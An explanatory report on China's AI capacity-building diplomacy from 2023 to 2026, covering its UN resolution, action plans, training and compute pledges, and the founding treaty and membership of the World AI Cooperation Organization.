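# China's position on AI capacity building, technology transfer and computing power for developing countries

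## How China's position took shape from 2023

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) should be an international public good, and that developing countries need outside help to build, use and regulate it. China set out its principles that year and secured a United Nations General Assembly resolution in 2024. It has since added action plans, training workshops and an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials usually call developing countries the "Global South", a group in which they include China.

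Chinese officials start from the problem of unequal access to AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly in July 2024 that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), Fu said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reported that Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned in September 2026 that AI might make the rich richer and the strong stronger, and that monopolies held by a few countries and companies would feed conflict.

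Outside evidence supports much of this. High-income countries dominate AI innovation, computing infrastructure and start-up funding, while AI use remains very limited in low-income economies, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025). Robert Lisinge, a director at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, told China's state news agency Xinhua that Africa stores only 2% of its data on the continent and that less than 1% of internet content is in indigenous African languages (*AI partnership with China creates opportunities for Africa's socioeconomic dev't*, 2026). His figures are better read as orders of magnitude than as measurements.

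The gap between rich and developing countries is narrower in AI use than in hardware, at least for middle-income countries. These countries accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). They also had one in five generative AI job vacancies. But they held roughly three-quarters of the world's people, so their use per person was still well below that of rich countries. The poorest countries were much closer to being shut out of AI altogether than Brazil or India.

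### The terms

AI capacity building means helping a country gain the people, institutions, data, models and infrastructure it needs to develop, use and regulate AI. The World Bank groups similar elements into "four Cs": connectivity, compute, context (data) and competency (skills). The term covers both a one-week seminar and a national data centre, so totals are hard to interpret. The UN's scientific panel on AI cautioned in November 2026 that compute, models and training numbers are only a partial measure, and that access alone does not ensure benefit. The panel also noted, in a brief that the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, that systems that do well in English may serve speakers of other languages badly.

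Technology transfer means passing on a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), source code, designs and know-how. Selling a finished product or service does not count. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Concessional access is access on better terms than the market offers, such as a grant, a subsidised price or a soft loan. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Chinese documents usually call such models "open source", although strictly an open-source model comes with more, including the code and information needed to rebuild it.

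The World Bank's *Data and AI* gives the example of a farmer diagnosing a crop pest with a basic smartphone. If an agriculture ministry wanted such a service for its cassava growers, training would be a course that teaches its field officers and programmers to choose, run and check the system. Technology transfer would mean handing over the weights, the code and the method so that the ministry's engineers could retrain the model on photographs of local pests and add a local language. Compute would be the servers they use to retrain the model and answer farmers' queries.

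A ministry that has trained staff but no model weights or servers still depends on someone else's app. If it has the weights but no servers, it cannot run the model at scale. A foreign company might also sell the ministry API access, which means using the model over the internet while it stays on the company's machines. The farmers would get their diagnoses, but the company could raise the price or end the service. If a donor paid half the server bill, that would be concessional access.

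The same distinctions matter for the phrase "public good", which economists use for something that is hard to stop people from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An open-weight model comes close, since any number of countries can copy the file. Compute is far from a public good, because an hour on a chip goes to one user and someone has to pay for the chip and the electricity.

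### The Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the date and setting. China's UN mission sent the text to the UN Secretary-General five days after the speech.

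The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven suggestions. Much of it concerns safety and regulation: human control over AI, testing based on risk, privacy, non-discrimination, ethical review, and restraint in military uses. On sovereignty, China asked AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they supply, and opposed using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other states' affairs.

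China based its argument about development on equality, holding that every state has the same right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, power or social system. It called for countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies to the public on open-source terms. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

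The text names no country, but it is clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. China was therefore defending its own supply of chips as well as the prospects of poorer states, and it has linked the two causes ever since. It also has export rules of its own.

The last of the eleven suggestions concerns developing countries. China asked for them to have more representation and voice in AI governance, and for other countries to cooperate with them and "provide assistance" in closing the gap. It also supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The text includes no sum of money, programme or deadline, and doesn't mention training courses or computing power. China made its offers of help after 2023.

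### Resolution 78/311

China then sought other governments' support for the idea. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that China had introduced, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Chinese media described the adoption as unanimous, but the General Assembly recorded it as "adopted without vote". This means that no state insisted on a vote, and a government with reservations could let the text through without endorsing every line.

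The resolution covers only non-military AI. In it the Assembly resolved to narrow the AI divide between and within countries, and encouraged governments and other donors to increase finance and technical assistance. Its most specific request goes to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so", a category with obvious room for China. The Assembly encouraged them to expand:

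- policy exchanges, knowledge sharing and technical assistance;
- "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms";
- personnel training, courses and workshops;
- research cooperation, including voluntary joint laboratories and capacity-building centres.

Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, this one is a non-binding recommendation, and its verbs are "encourages" and "calls upon". The phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which is standard in UN texts, leaves the owner of a technology free to set a price or refuse. The preamble also mentions respect for intellectual property rights. The resolution does not mention compute, and its closest reference is to "access to infrastructure". It set a date for only one task. The Secretary-General was to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on developing countries' difficulties, and to do this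 "within existing resources".

China gave up, or at least softened, parts of its 2023 Initiative to win consensus on the resolution. The Initiative never uses the phrase "human rights", which recurs throughout the resolution. It called for open-source release without qualification, while the resolution invites weighing the benefits and risks of open-source AI. The resolution also replaces the Initiative's attack on monopolies and coercive measures with a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and its preamble expresses concern about actions inconsistent with international law. Some of the shared vocabulary came from the United States. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that the resolution followed a US-led one on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly had adopted that March and which the Chinese-led text reaffirms.

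China gained a text with very wide support that treats help with AI as a matter for international cooperation. Chinese officials have cited it regularly since.

### Zambia and the Group of Friends

Within two months of the resolution, China's government and the UN Secretariat held a first workshop on AI capacity building in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries, according to a speech by Foreign Minister Wang Yi published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Wang gave the speech on 25 September 2024 at a high-level meeting that China and Zambia co-hosted during the General Assembly. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended the meeting, including the president of Serbia, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

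Wang used the occasion to announce the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the 2024 Action Plan). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he also said that AI should not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. He proposed that China and Zambia set up a standing group at the UN to carry the resolution forward.

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building held its first meeting in New York on 3 December 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal circle of states that support a common cause, with no treaty basis and no binding decisions. China, the main sponsor, co-chairs the group with Zambia, a developing African country. Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese-language media and political discourse, is wary of the name. It noted that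 "friendship" in Communist Party diplomacy generally carries an expectation that the friend will accommodate China's core interests.

The group's membership is hard to establish because the public figures count attendance at meetings. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain and France, attended the launch, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, but this does not show that those countries joined. CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reports that more than 70 countries attended a side event in May 2025. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026) reports that over 120 people from "more than 50 countries and international organizations" attended the meeting of 5 May 2026. The reported numbers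 have fallen, though the organisers may not have counted the same way each time.

The fullest account of the group's output comes from China. Fu told the group that by May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, and that the workshops had brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. He spoke of two years of work, although the group had held its inaugural meeting only seventeen months earlier. He also said that "various projects" had produced tangible results, but he did not name them. The workshops are a respectable exchange programme for officials, but they are small relative to the problem Fu describes, and his account describes no transfer of technology or supply of compute.

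Some participants at the same meeting seemed to want more. Luo Hui of the China Association for Science and Technology spoke of moving from "framework consensus" to work on particular sectors. Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to Zambia's UN mission.

Two more workshops took place in 2026. The first, in Hangzhou in late May, was for senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Fu had announced it as a joint event of the group and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials* describes the UN department as the organiser, and in its opening remarks the UN thanked the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province and Zhejiang University for their support. The second ran at Peking University from 7 to 12 September,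 with participants from 37 countries. Global Times reported it as China's own event, so it may not count as one of the group's workshops.

### From equal rights to independent capability

In 2023 China said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. On 26 October 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that each state is entitled to "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", in the translation given by People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). This is a more demanding standard, because it implies that somebody will help countries obtain these capabilities, not just that others will not obstruct them.

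Guo was commenting on a progress report on the 2024 Action Plan. He summarised its view as access being the starting point and independent development the goal (卢, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径*). For joint supply, he listed models, data, talent "and other elements". He did not name computing power, the scarcest and most expensive element, although Fu had included it in May.

In September 2026, Fu told the Security Council that countries have the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on their needs and "the laws of the market", according to 东南网's Chinese-language report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). China thus asks for open markets, in which its own companies sell, while also describing AI as a public good.

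The main later steps were these:

- **26 July 2025:** China published the 2025 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which describes AI as an "international public good".
- **September 2025:** China launched an "AI+" international cooperation initiative during the General Assembly, according to 千龙网's *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026).
- **16 July 2026:** 29 countries became founding members of WAICO at a signing ceremony in Shanghai, according to 千龙网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之四* (2026).
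- **17 July 2026:** Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as reported in Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026).
- **17 July 2026:** China's National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development (the 2026 Cooperation Plan).
- **October 2026:** China released its progress report on the 2024 Action Plan at a forum in Xiong'an.

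## What the policy documents promise on training, technology and computing power

China's promises are most precise on training and least precise on computing power. The government issued three action plans between September 2024 and July 2026, and Xi announced further pledges in July and November 2026. China gave figures for only four AI offers: ten workshops, 5,000 training places, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. It gave no figures for computing power or technology transfer.

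The documents differ in who commits to act. The 2024 Action Plan (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*) lists ten things that China itself is prepared to do. The 2025 Action Plan, which came out of a conference in Shanghai, repeats the phrase "we need to", addressed to governments, companies and researchers everywhere. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued the 2026 Cooperation Plan with other departments. Most sentences in its Chinese text have no grammatical subject. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) uses the plainest wording, "China will provide". None of these texts is a treaty, and no other government could enforce them.

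| Subject | Offer | Who is to act | How much | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2024 Action Plan: workshops and seminars | Chinese government | 10 | End of 2025 |
| Training | 2024 Action Plan: short and medium-term programmes | Chinese government | No figure | No date |
| Training | Xi, July 2026: training and seminar places | China | 5,000 | Within five years |
| Training | 2026 Cooperation Plan: joint training of top specialists | Universities, research institutes, companies | No figure | No date |
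| Technology | 2024 Action Plan: joint laboratories, cooperation on AI models | China and partner countries | No figure | No date |
| Technology | 2025 Action Plan: open flow of "non-sensitive" technology | "We" (all parties) | No figure | No date |
| Technology | 2026 Cooperation Plan: sharing of large models, basic algorithms and tools | Nobody named | No figure | No date |
| Technology | Xi, July 2026: AI application centres | China and regional groupings | Six groupings | Within five years |
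| Technology | Xi, July 2026: MAZU weather-warning system | China | 30 countries | Within five years |
| Compute | 2024 Action Plan: jointly developed AI infrastructure | China and partner countries | No figure | No date |
| Compute | 2025 Action Plan: computing power, data centres, a common standard | "We" (all parties) | No figure | No date |
| Compute | 2026 Cooperation Plan: "inclusive" computing services for developing countries | Nobody named | No figure | No date |

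China gave no budget for any of these offers and did not say who would pay for them. Xi's wording suggests that China will pay for the training places, but it leaves open whether that includes air fares and living costs. The account of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), repeats the three July pledges almost word for word and adds no terms.

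### Training

The 2024 Action Plan has five goals: connecting AI and digital infrastructure, applying AI in industry, training people, making data safer and more diverse, and keeping AI safe and controllable. Nine of its ten actions begin "China is ready to" or "The Chinese government is ready to", a diplomatic formula that expresses willingness and leaves the next step to a partner. China used the word "will" only for training, where it promised short- and medium-term courses for developing countries, and ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. It did not specify the length, syllabus or number of participants for the courses or the events.

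Xi's July 2026 pledge of 5,000 training places over five years is easier to measure. It comes to 1,000 places a year if spread evenly. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, that is seven or eight places a year for each country, or about 37 in total. In a small island state, this might soon be enough to train every official who works on digital policy. In Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, it would make little difference unless the trainees went on to teach others.

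The amount of training China provides depends on the length of the courses as much as the number of places. The workshop at Peking University in September 2026 ran for six days. If every course were that long, China would be offering 6,000 days of training a year, roughly the number of days 27 people work in a year. If every place were on a one-year degree, the same pledge would provide nearly forty times as much training. Xi spoke of "training and seminar programs", which suggests shorter courses.

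Even so, the pledge is a large increase on earlier training. The three workshops that Fu credited to the Group of Friends drew nearly 200 people in total. At that size, China would need about 75 workshops to fill 5,000 places, or 15 a year.

In the 2026 Cooperation Plan, the NDRC took a different approach to training, proposing that universities, research institutes and companies from different countries train top specialists together, and that governments agree on occupational standards and skills certificates. Common certificates could help a Kenyan engineer's qualifications gain recognition abroad. Whoever drafts them would also gain some influence over which tools engineers learn to use.

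### Technology

The phrase "technology transfer" does not occur in the English texts of the 2024 and 2025 plans or the Chinese text of the 2026 plan. China came closest to it in 2024, when it offered to build joint laboratories, cooperate on research and development of AI models, and help create open-source communities "in a responsible manner". A joint laboratory can pass on a good deal of know-how, because engineers who build a model together learn how to build the next one, but it can also do little more than display technology. The benefit depends largely on who owns the results and who may take the code home, and China set no terms on either.

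In the 2024 plan, China also called for full implementation of resolution 78/311, which encourages technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The plan therefore includes technology transfer by reference to the resolution, under which owners can refuse to transfer their technology.

The 2025 Action Plan contains more about technology, though much of it is about openness in general. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", without specifying whose. It also includes the "transformation of research outcomes", which in Chinese policy usually means turning research into products rather than technology transfer. Another passage supports sharing technical and API documentation. API documentation helps programmers send queries to a model but does not give them the model itself.

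The 2025 plan refers to "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" but does not define "non-sensitive", so each government can presumably decide for itself what the term covers. A ministry could probably still get the code of an old translation model, but probably not the design of an advanced chip.

The NDRC went furthest, in July 2026. Under the heading of open source, the Chinese text that Yicai published calls for sharing general-purpose large models, basic algorithms and software tools, and for supporting countries in adapting open-source models to local needs. This covers part of technology transfer. A ministry that had downloaded a model could keep using it if relations with China worsened, but it might not learn how the developer built it.

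Companies own most of these models, however, and the Chinese government did not promise to make them share. The Shanghai conference where Xi spoke issued a chair's statement the same day. The Chinese text, carried by the state broadcaster's news service as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (央视新闻, 2026), supports open source while respecting companies' own choices and protecting intellectual property. A Chinese developer that kept its best model closed would be acting within this policy.

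Xi's other two July pledges are more about using AI than transferring technology. China is to develop AI application centres with six groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in Southeast Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a mainly Asian security and economic bloc. Xi did not say where the centres would be, who would own them or what equipment they would hold. Coverage is also uneven, since Egypt belongs to three of the groupings and Fiji to none.

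MAZU, an AI-based system that warns of dangerous weather, is the most concrete offer outside training. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited it in Shanghai as the sort of project that can bring results soon. Xi promised to "enable 30 countries to use" the system. That is access to a service, and it would become technology transfer only if local forecasters also received the code and the skills to change it, though a country exposed to cyclones may well care more about a timely warning than about source code.

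### Computing power

In 2024 China offered to "jointly develop AI infrastructure", which might include data centres, and to improve data infrastructure, but it did not mention computing power. The 2025 Action Plan calls for faster construction of "intelligent computing power" and data centres, together with clean electricity and new networks, and for a "unified computing power standard system". The plan doesn't explain the standard. Common units and specifications could help a government compare offers from rival data centres or move its work from one to another, but they would not provide it with chips.

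The 2025 plan also encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries build infrastructure. China surely counts itself among the leading countries, but the plan does not name it. The same passage recommends events that match suppliers of AI with buyers, so the help could include ordinary sales.

The 2026 Cooperation Plan has eight initiatives, on data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, standards, safety and ethics. The computing power initiative is three sentences long. The first calls for connecting computing facilities. The second is the most important and reads, in translation, "provide inclusive intelligent computing services to developing countries". In the third, the NDRC proposes building infrastructure that runs on green energy to support the sustainable development of AI worldwide.

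The Chinese text includes no price, volume, eligibility rule, budget or date, so an official in Zambia could not tell from it whether the country qualified, how many hours of computing it might get, what they would cost or where to apply. The other seven initiatives are just as brief, so the plan may be an outline that other bodies are meant to fill in. *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), by the policy research firm Trivium China, takes this view and calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not mention WAICO.

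How much the NDRC promised depends almost entirely on the meaning of one adjective, *puhui* (普惠), translated as "inclusive". The word combines "widespread" and "benefit". Chinese officials also use it for "inclusive finance", meaning affordable financial services for small firms and poor households. The NDRC thus hinted at affordability without setting a price, and a cheap commercial cloud service could fit the description as well as a subsidised one.

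English summaries word the offer slightly differently. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) and Lexiscn's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) refer to "inclusive access to AI computing power". An earlier news item, Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), uses "more inclusive intelligent computing services", which is closer to the Chinese. "Services" is the more limited term, because a country that buys a computing service rents time on machines that somebody else owns and can switch off.

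China has not said where those machines would be. The chair's statement recommends large computing clusters in regions with plentiful renewable energy. That could mean a solar-powered data centre in Namibia, or one in western China that sells computing power to Namibia over a cable. Namibia's control over its data and its bills would be very different in each case.

Computing infrastructure is expensive wherever it is located. Gill put global investment related to AI at nearly $1 trillion in 2026, much of it for infrastructure. He suggested that developing countries pool their experience of building data centres so that others could make better decisions on budgets, technology and suppliers. His advice assumes these countries will be customers choosing among offers. At the same conference, Houlin Zhao, a former head of the UN's telecommunication agency, called for more investment in broadband,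 electricity and cloud computing, and said that developing countries should not remain mere consumers of technology.

### The APEC summit in Shenzhen

In November 2026, China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies that includes the United States. Xi promised $20 million for APEC's practical cooperation, a centre in Shenzhen for Asia-Pacific studies, and cooperation institutions for digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and small businesses, according to Xinhua's *Xi announces measures to consistently support Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2026). He made no new pledge specific to AI, though some of the $20 million might go to AI projects. If APEC divided the money equally among its members, each would get less than $1 million for all practical cooperation, including AI.

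Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, spoke about AI in more general terms, urging members to build "an open ecosystem for innovation" and encourage wide use of AI. Li and Sun (2026), in *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen*, reported that the leaders also commended an APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030. The initiative is a collective text, not a Chinese offer, and APEC (2026) describes the forum's principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building".

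### The case against technology restrictions

China also complains about what richer countries withhold. In a July 2026 speech, Xi urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He did not describe the old injustice, but he had opened the speech with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The implication is that countries that missed earlier technological revolutions suffered for generations, and that they could miss this one because others shut them out.

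The argument linking trade restrictions to development is roughly that AI raises productivity in many industries at once, so countries without it fall further behind. Most developing countries cannot make advanced chips or train leading models, and must obtain them from the few countries that can. When a government limits exports on security grounds, buyers have fewer suppliers and face higher prices, and the poorest buyers are least able to cope. By this reasoning, open trade in AI is a form of development policy.

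The chair's statement contains most of these steps. It presents the uneven distribution of resources and the unfair distribution of power as problems for international cooperation to solve. It proposes international trade rules for AI, stable supply chains, fair competition for companies from all countries and a bigger role for developing countries in the global division of labour. In *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, Xi (2026) made the same case to business leaders in Shenzhen without mentioning chips: "Opening doors brings progress while closing doors leaves one behind."

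China has softened its language since it attacked monopolies and coercive measures in its 2023 Initiative, but it has not withdrawn that document. When a UN commission on science and technology asked for views on AI in late 2025, the contribution from China (2025) opened with the Initiative.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Having fewer suppliers usually means worse terms, and a country that can choose between American and Chinese models can bargain with both. China also has an interest in the conclusion, since its companies would gain from easier access to chips and foreign customers. It would therefore probably oppose the restrictions even if they didn't harm developing countries.

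Export controls are not the main obstacle for the poorest countries. If the United States lifted its chip controls on China, a health ministry with unreliable electricity, no data centre and two programmers would still have the same problems. The ministry might benefit indirectly, because Chinese companies with more chips could offer more computing abroad. Middle-income countries that can afford data centres have more to gain from open trade.

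By using the word "overstretching," Xi also conceded that some security limits are legitimate, but he did not say how to tell a proper restriction from an excessive one. The United States defends its controls by arguing that advanced chips could strengthen China's armed forces. China also accepts the principle of security limits in its 2025 plan, which includes a reservation for "sensitive" technology, and it restricts some exports too.

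### Transfer and concessional access

None of the texts makes a commitment to transfer technology, which would have to specify the technology, the provider and the terms. The NDRC's support for sharing large models and algorithms comes closest and has real value, but the NDRC promised only to encourage sharing and left companies to decide what to share. The three plans don't mention chip designs or manufacturing methods.

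There is a somewhat better case that the plan promises concessional compute. The NDRC used the verb "provide" and an adjective that suggests low cost, and it named developing countries as the recipients. Chinese ministries wrote the plan, so the natural reading is that China would be the provider. This wording goes well beyond anything in the 2023 Initiative or the 2024 Action Plan.

The offer still falls short of a commitment to concessional access. It gives no price, so nobody can compare it with the market, and no quantity, so China could honour it with a single pilot project. The NDRC could resolve this by publishing a discount, a number of chip-hours for each country and a list of who is eligible.

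## The World AI Cooperation Organization: its treaty, members and critics

WAICO could become the body that carries out these plans, but in November 2026 China was still setting it up. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day China published its 2025 Action Plan. At that stage China was offering training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China presented the proposal as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide (CGTN, 2026).

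Xi took up the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, and by June 2026 his government was inviting all parties to join (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech. Wang Yi signed for China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

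### The founding agreement

The table follows a summary of the agreement's main articles by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. The summary is not a substitute for the treaty's exact wording.

| Article | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Aims | Human-centred AI available to all; cooperation without discrimination; wider access to AI technologies and services; joint handling of risks |
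| 3 | Functions | In civilian AI only: matching supply with demand, capacity building, aligning strategies, rules and technical standards, encouraging open source, working with the UN and other organisations |
| 5 | Organs | A Council and a Secretariat |
| 6 | Council | Takes the decisions; elects a chair at its annual plenary, with regard to geographical balance |
| 7 | Voting | Two-thirds of members must attend; consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting |
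| 9 | Funding | Members' annual contributions, outside contributions, revenue from projects |
| 10 | Joining | Open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | At least one year's written notice; existing obligations remain |

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions and that the Council may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Observer status would let a cautious government watch the Council at work before deciding whether to join.

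Magliveras describes no duty on members to share technology or computing power. The functions in Article 3 belong to the organisation, and most are expressed in mild verbs such as "enhance", "strengthen" and "encourage". The only specific obligation of members he discusses is paying their annual contributions. The treaty could contain a stronger duty that he left out, but a lawyer would be unlikely to omit a clause requiring governments to hand over models or chips. The aim of wider access to "technologies and services" is also compatible with selling them.

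The voting rule, as Magliveras describes it, gives China no veto. If all 29 original signatories ratified the agreement, 20 would have to attend a Council session. If all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision over the objections of the other six. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds.) With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China could therefore lose a vote, though as host and probably the main supplier of AI to the other members it would have influence beyond its own vote.

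Magliveras is more worried about the early stages. WAICO could start work after three ratifications, and two of its three members would be enough for a session. He warns that a single vote could then settle a matter, although under the usual counting rules this would happen only if the other member present abstained. The low threshold allows WAICO to begin quickly, but it could let two or three governments control a nominally global organisation for some time.

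The Council is to base members' financial contributions on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. A country's class there determines how many units of the budget it pays, and the least developed countries have their own class. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. A poor country could probably join cheaply, but Magliveras reports no figures.

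WAICO may also accept money or assistance from companies, individuals and other organisations, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A cloud company could, for example, donate computing power, giving members cheap access to it. Donors could also use such gifts to win customers, so the Council would have to distinguish assistance from marketing. Magliveras takes the clause on revenue from "cooperative projects" to mean that WAICO may sell services itself.

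### Three work priorities

SESEC lists capacity building first among WAICO's priorities, followed by matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. The capacity-building methods are much the same as those in resolution 78/311. WAICO would add a permanent staff and a budget to a programme that has so far depended on separate workshops and an informal Group of Friends.

Matching supply with demand means putting a government that wants an AI system in touch with someone who can provide it. A ministry of agriculture with no staff to survey the market might describe the crop-disease service it needs, and companies or institutes in other member states could respond. As with the matching events in the 2025 Action Plan, the result could be an ordinary sale. The platform is likely to bring Chinese companies a good deal of business, because few other members have comparable AI industries.

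Support for the UN covers work towards the Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024.

Cambodia, a member, has asked for more than training and introductions. In Shanghai, its prime minister, Hun Manet, called for practical results such as broader access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global.

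### Members and absentees

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July 2026: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). This brought the total to 37. Xinhua reported that by 9 November the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was referring to 38 founding members, but he did not name the newest. Most of these countries are strictly signatories, because their governments have not yet ratified the agreement.

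SESEC's list of the 37 countries puts sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Besides China and Russia, the larger members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Vietnam, Iran and South Africa. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, also signed.

The August list includes no G7 or European Union country. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing. Seven of the eleven ASEAN states had signed by then, but Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste had not. Thailand's prime minister had spoken at the Shanghai conference, so attendance there does not reliably indicate membership.

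SESEC reported an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure is too high. By UN estimates for 2025, the 37 countries have about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's 8.2 billion. China accounts for 1.4 billion of them. The other 36 members have about 1.9 billion people, or 23% of the world total, including around 750 million in Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. India's accession would raise the members' share to about 58%, a larger increase than any other country would bring.

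Population is also a poor guide to what members can offer one another. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technological capabilities. If many members need AI and China supplies most of it, the organisation would function largely as a channel for Chinese aid and exports, even with equal votes in the Council.

### Relations with the UN and Western-led bodies

WAICO is legally separate from the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a Caixin report, described it as a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Critics can reasonably ask why a government that wants the UN at the centre of AI governance would found another organisation in Shanghai.

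China replies that WAICO supplements the UN. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Article 3 includes promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His welcome makes it hard to argue that the UN leadership regards WAICO as hostile, but WAICO is not part of the UN. In the same speech, Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table, which WAICO cannot yet offer in practice.

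The UN has its own programmes in this field. According to Caixin Global's summary, Guterres told the conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network on AI capacity building, and that the UN would soon propose a global AI development fund. The fund and WAICO might compete for money from donors with fixed budgets.

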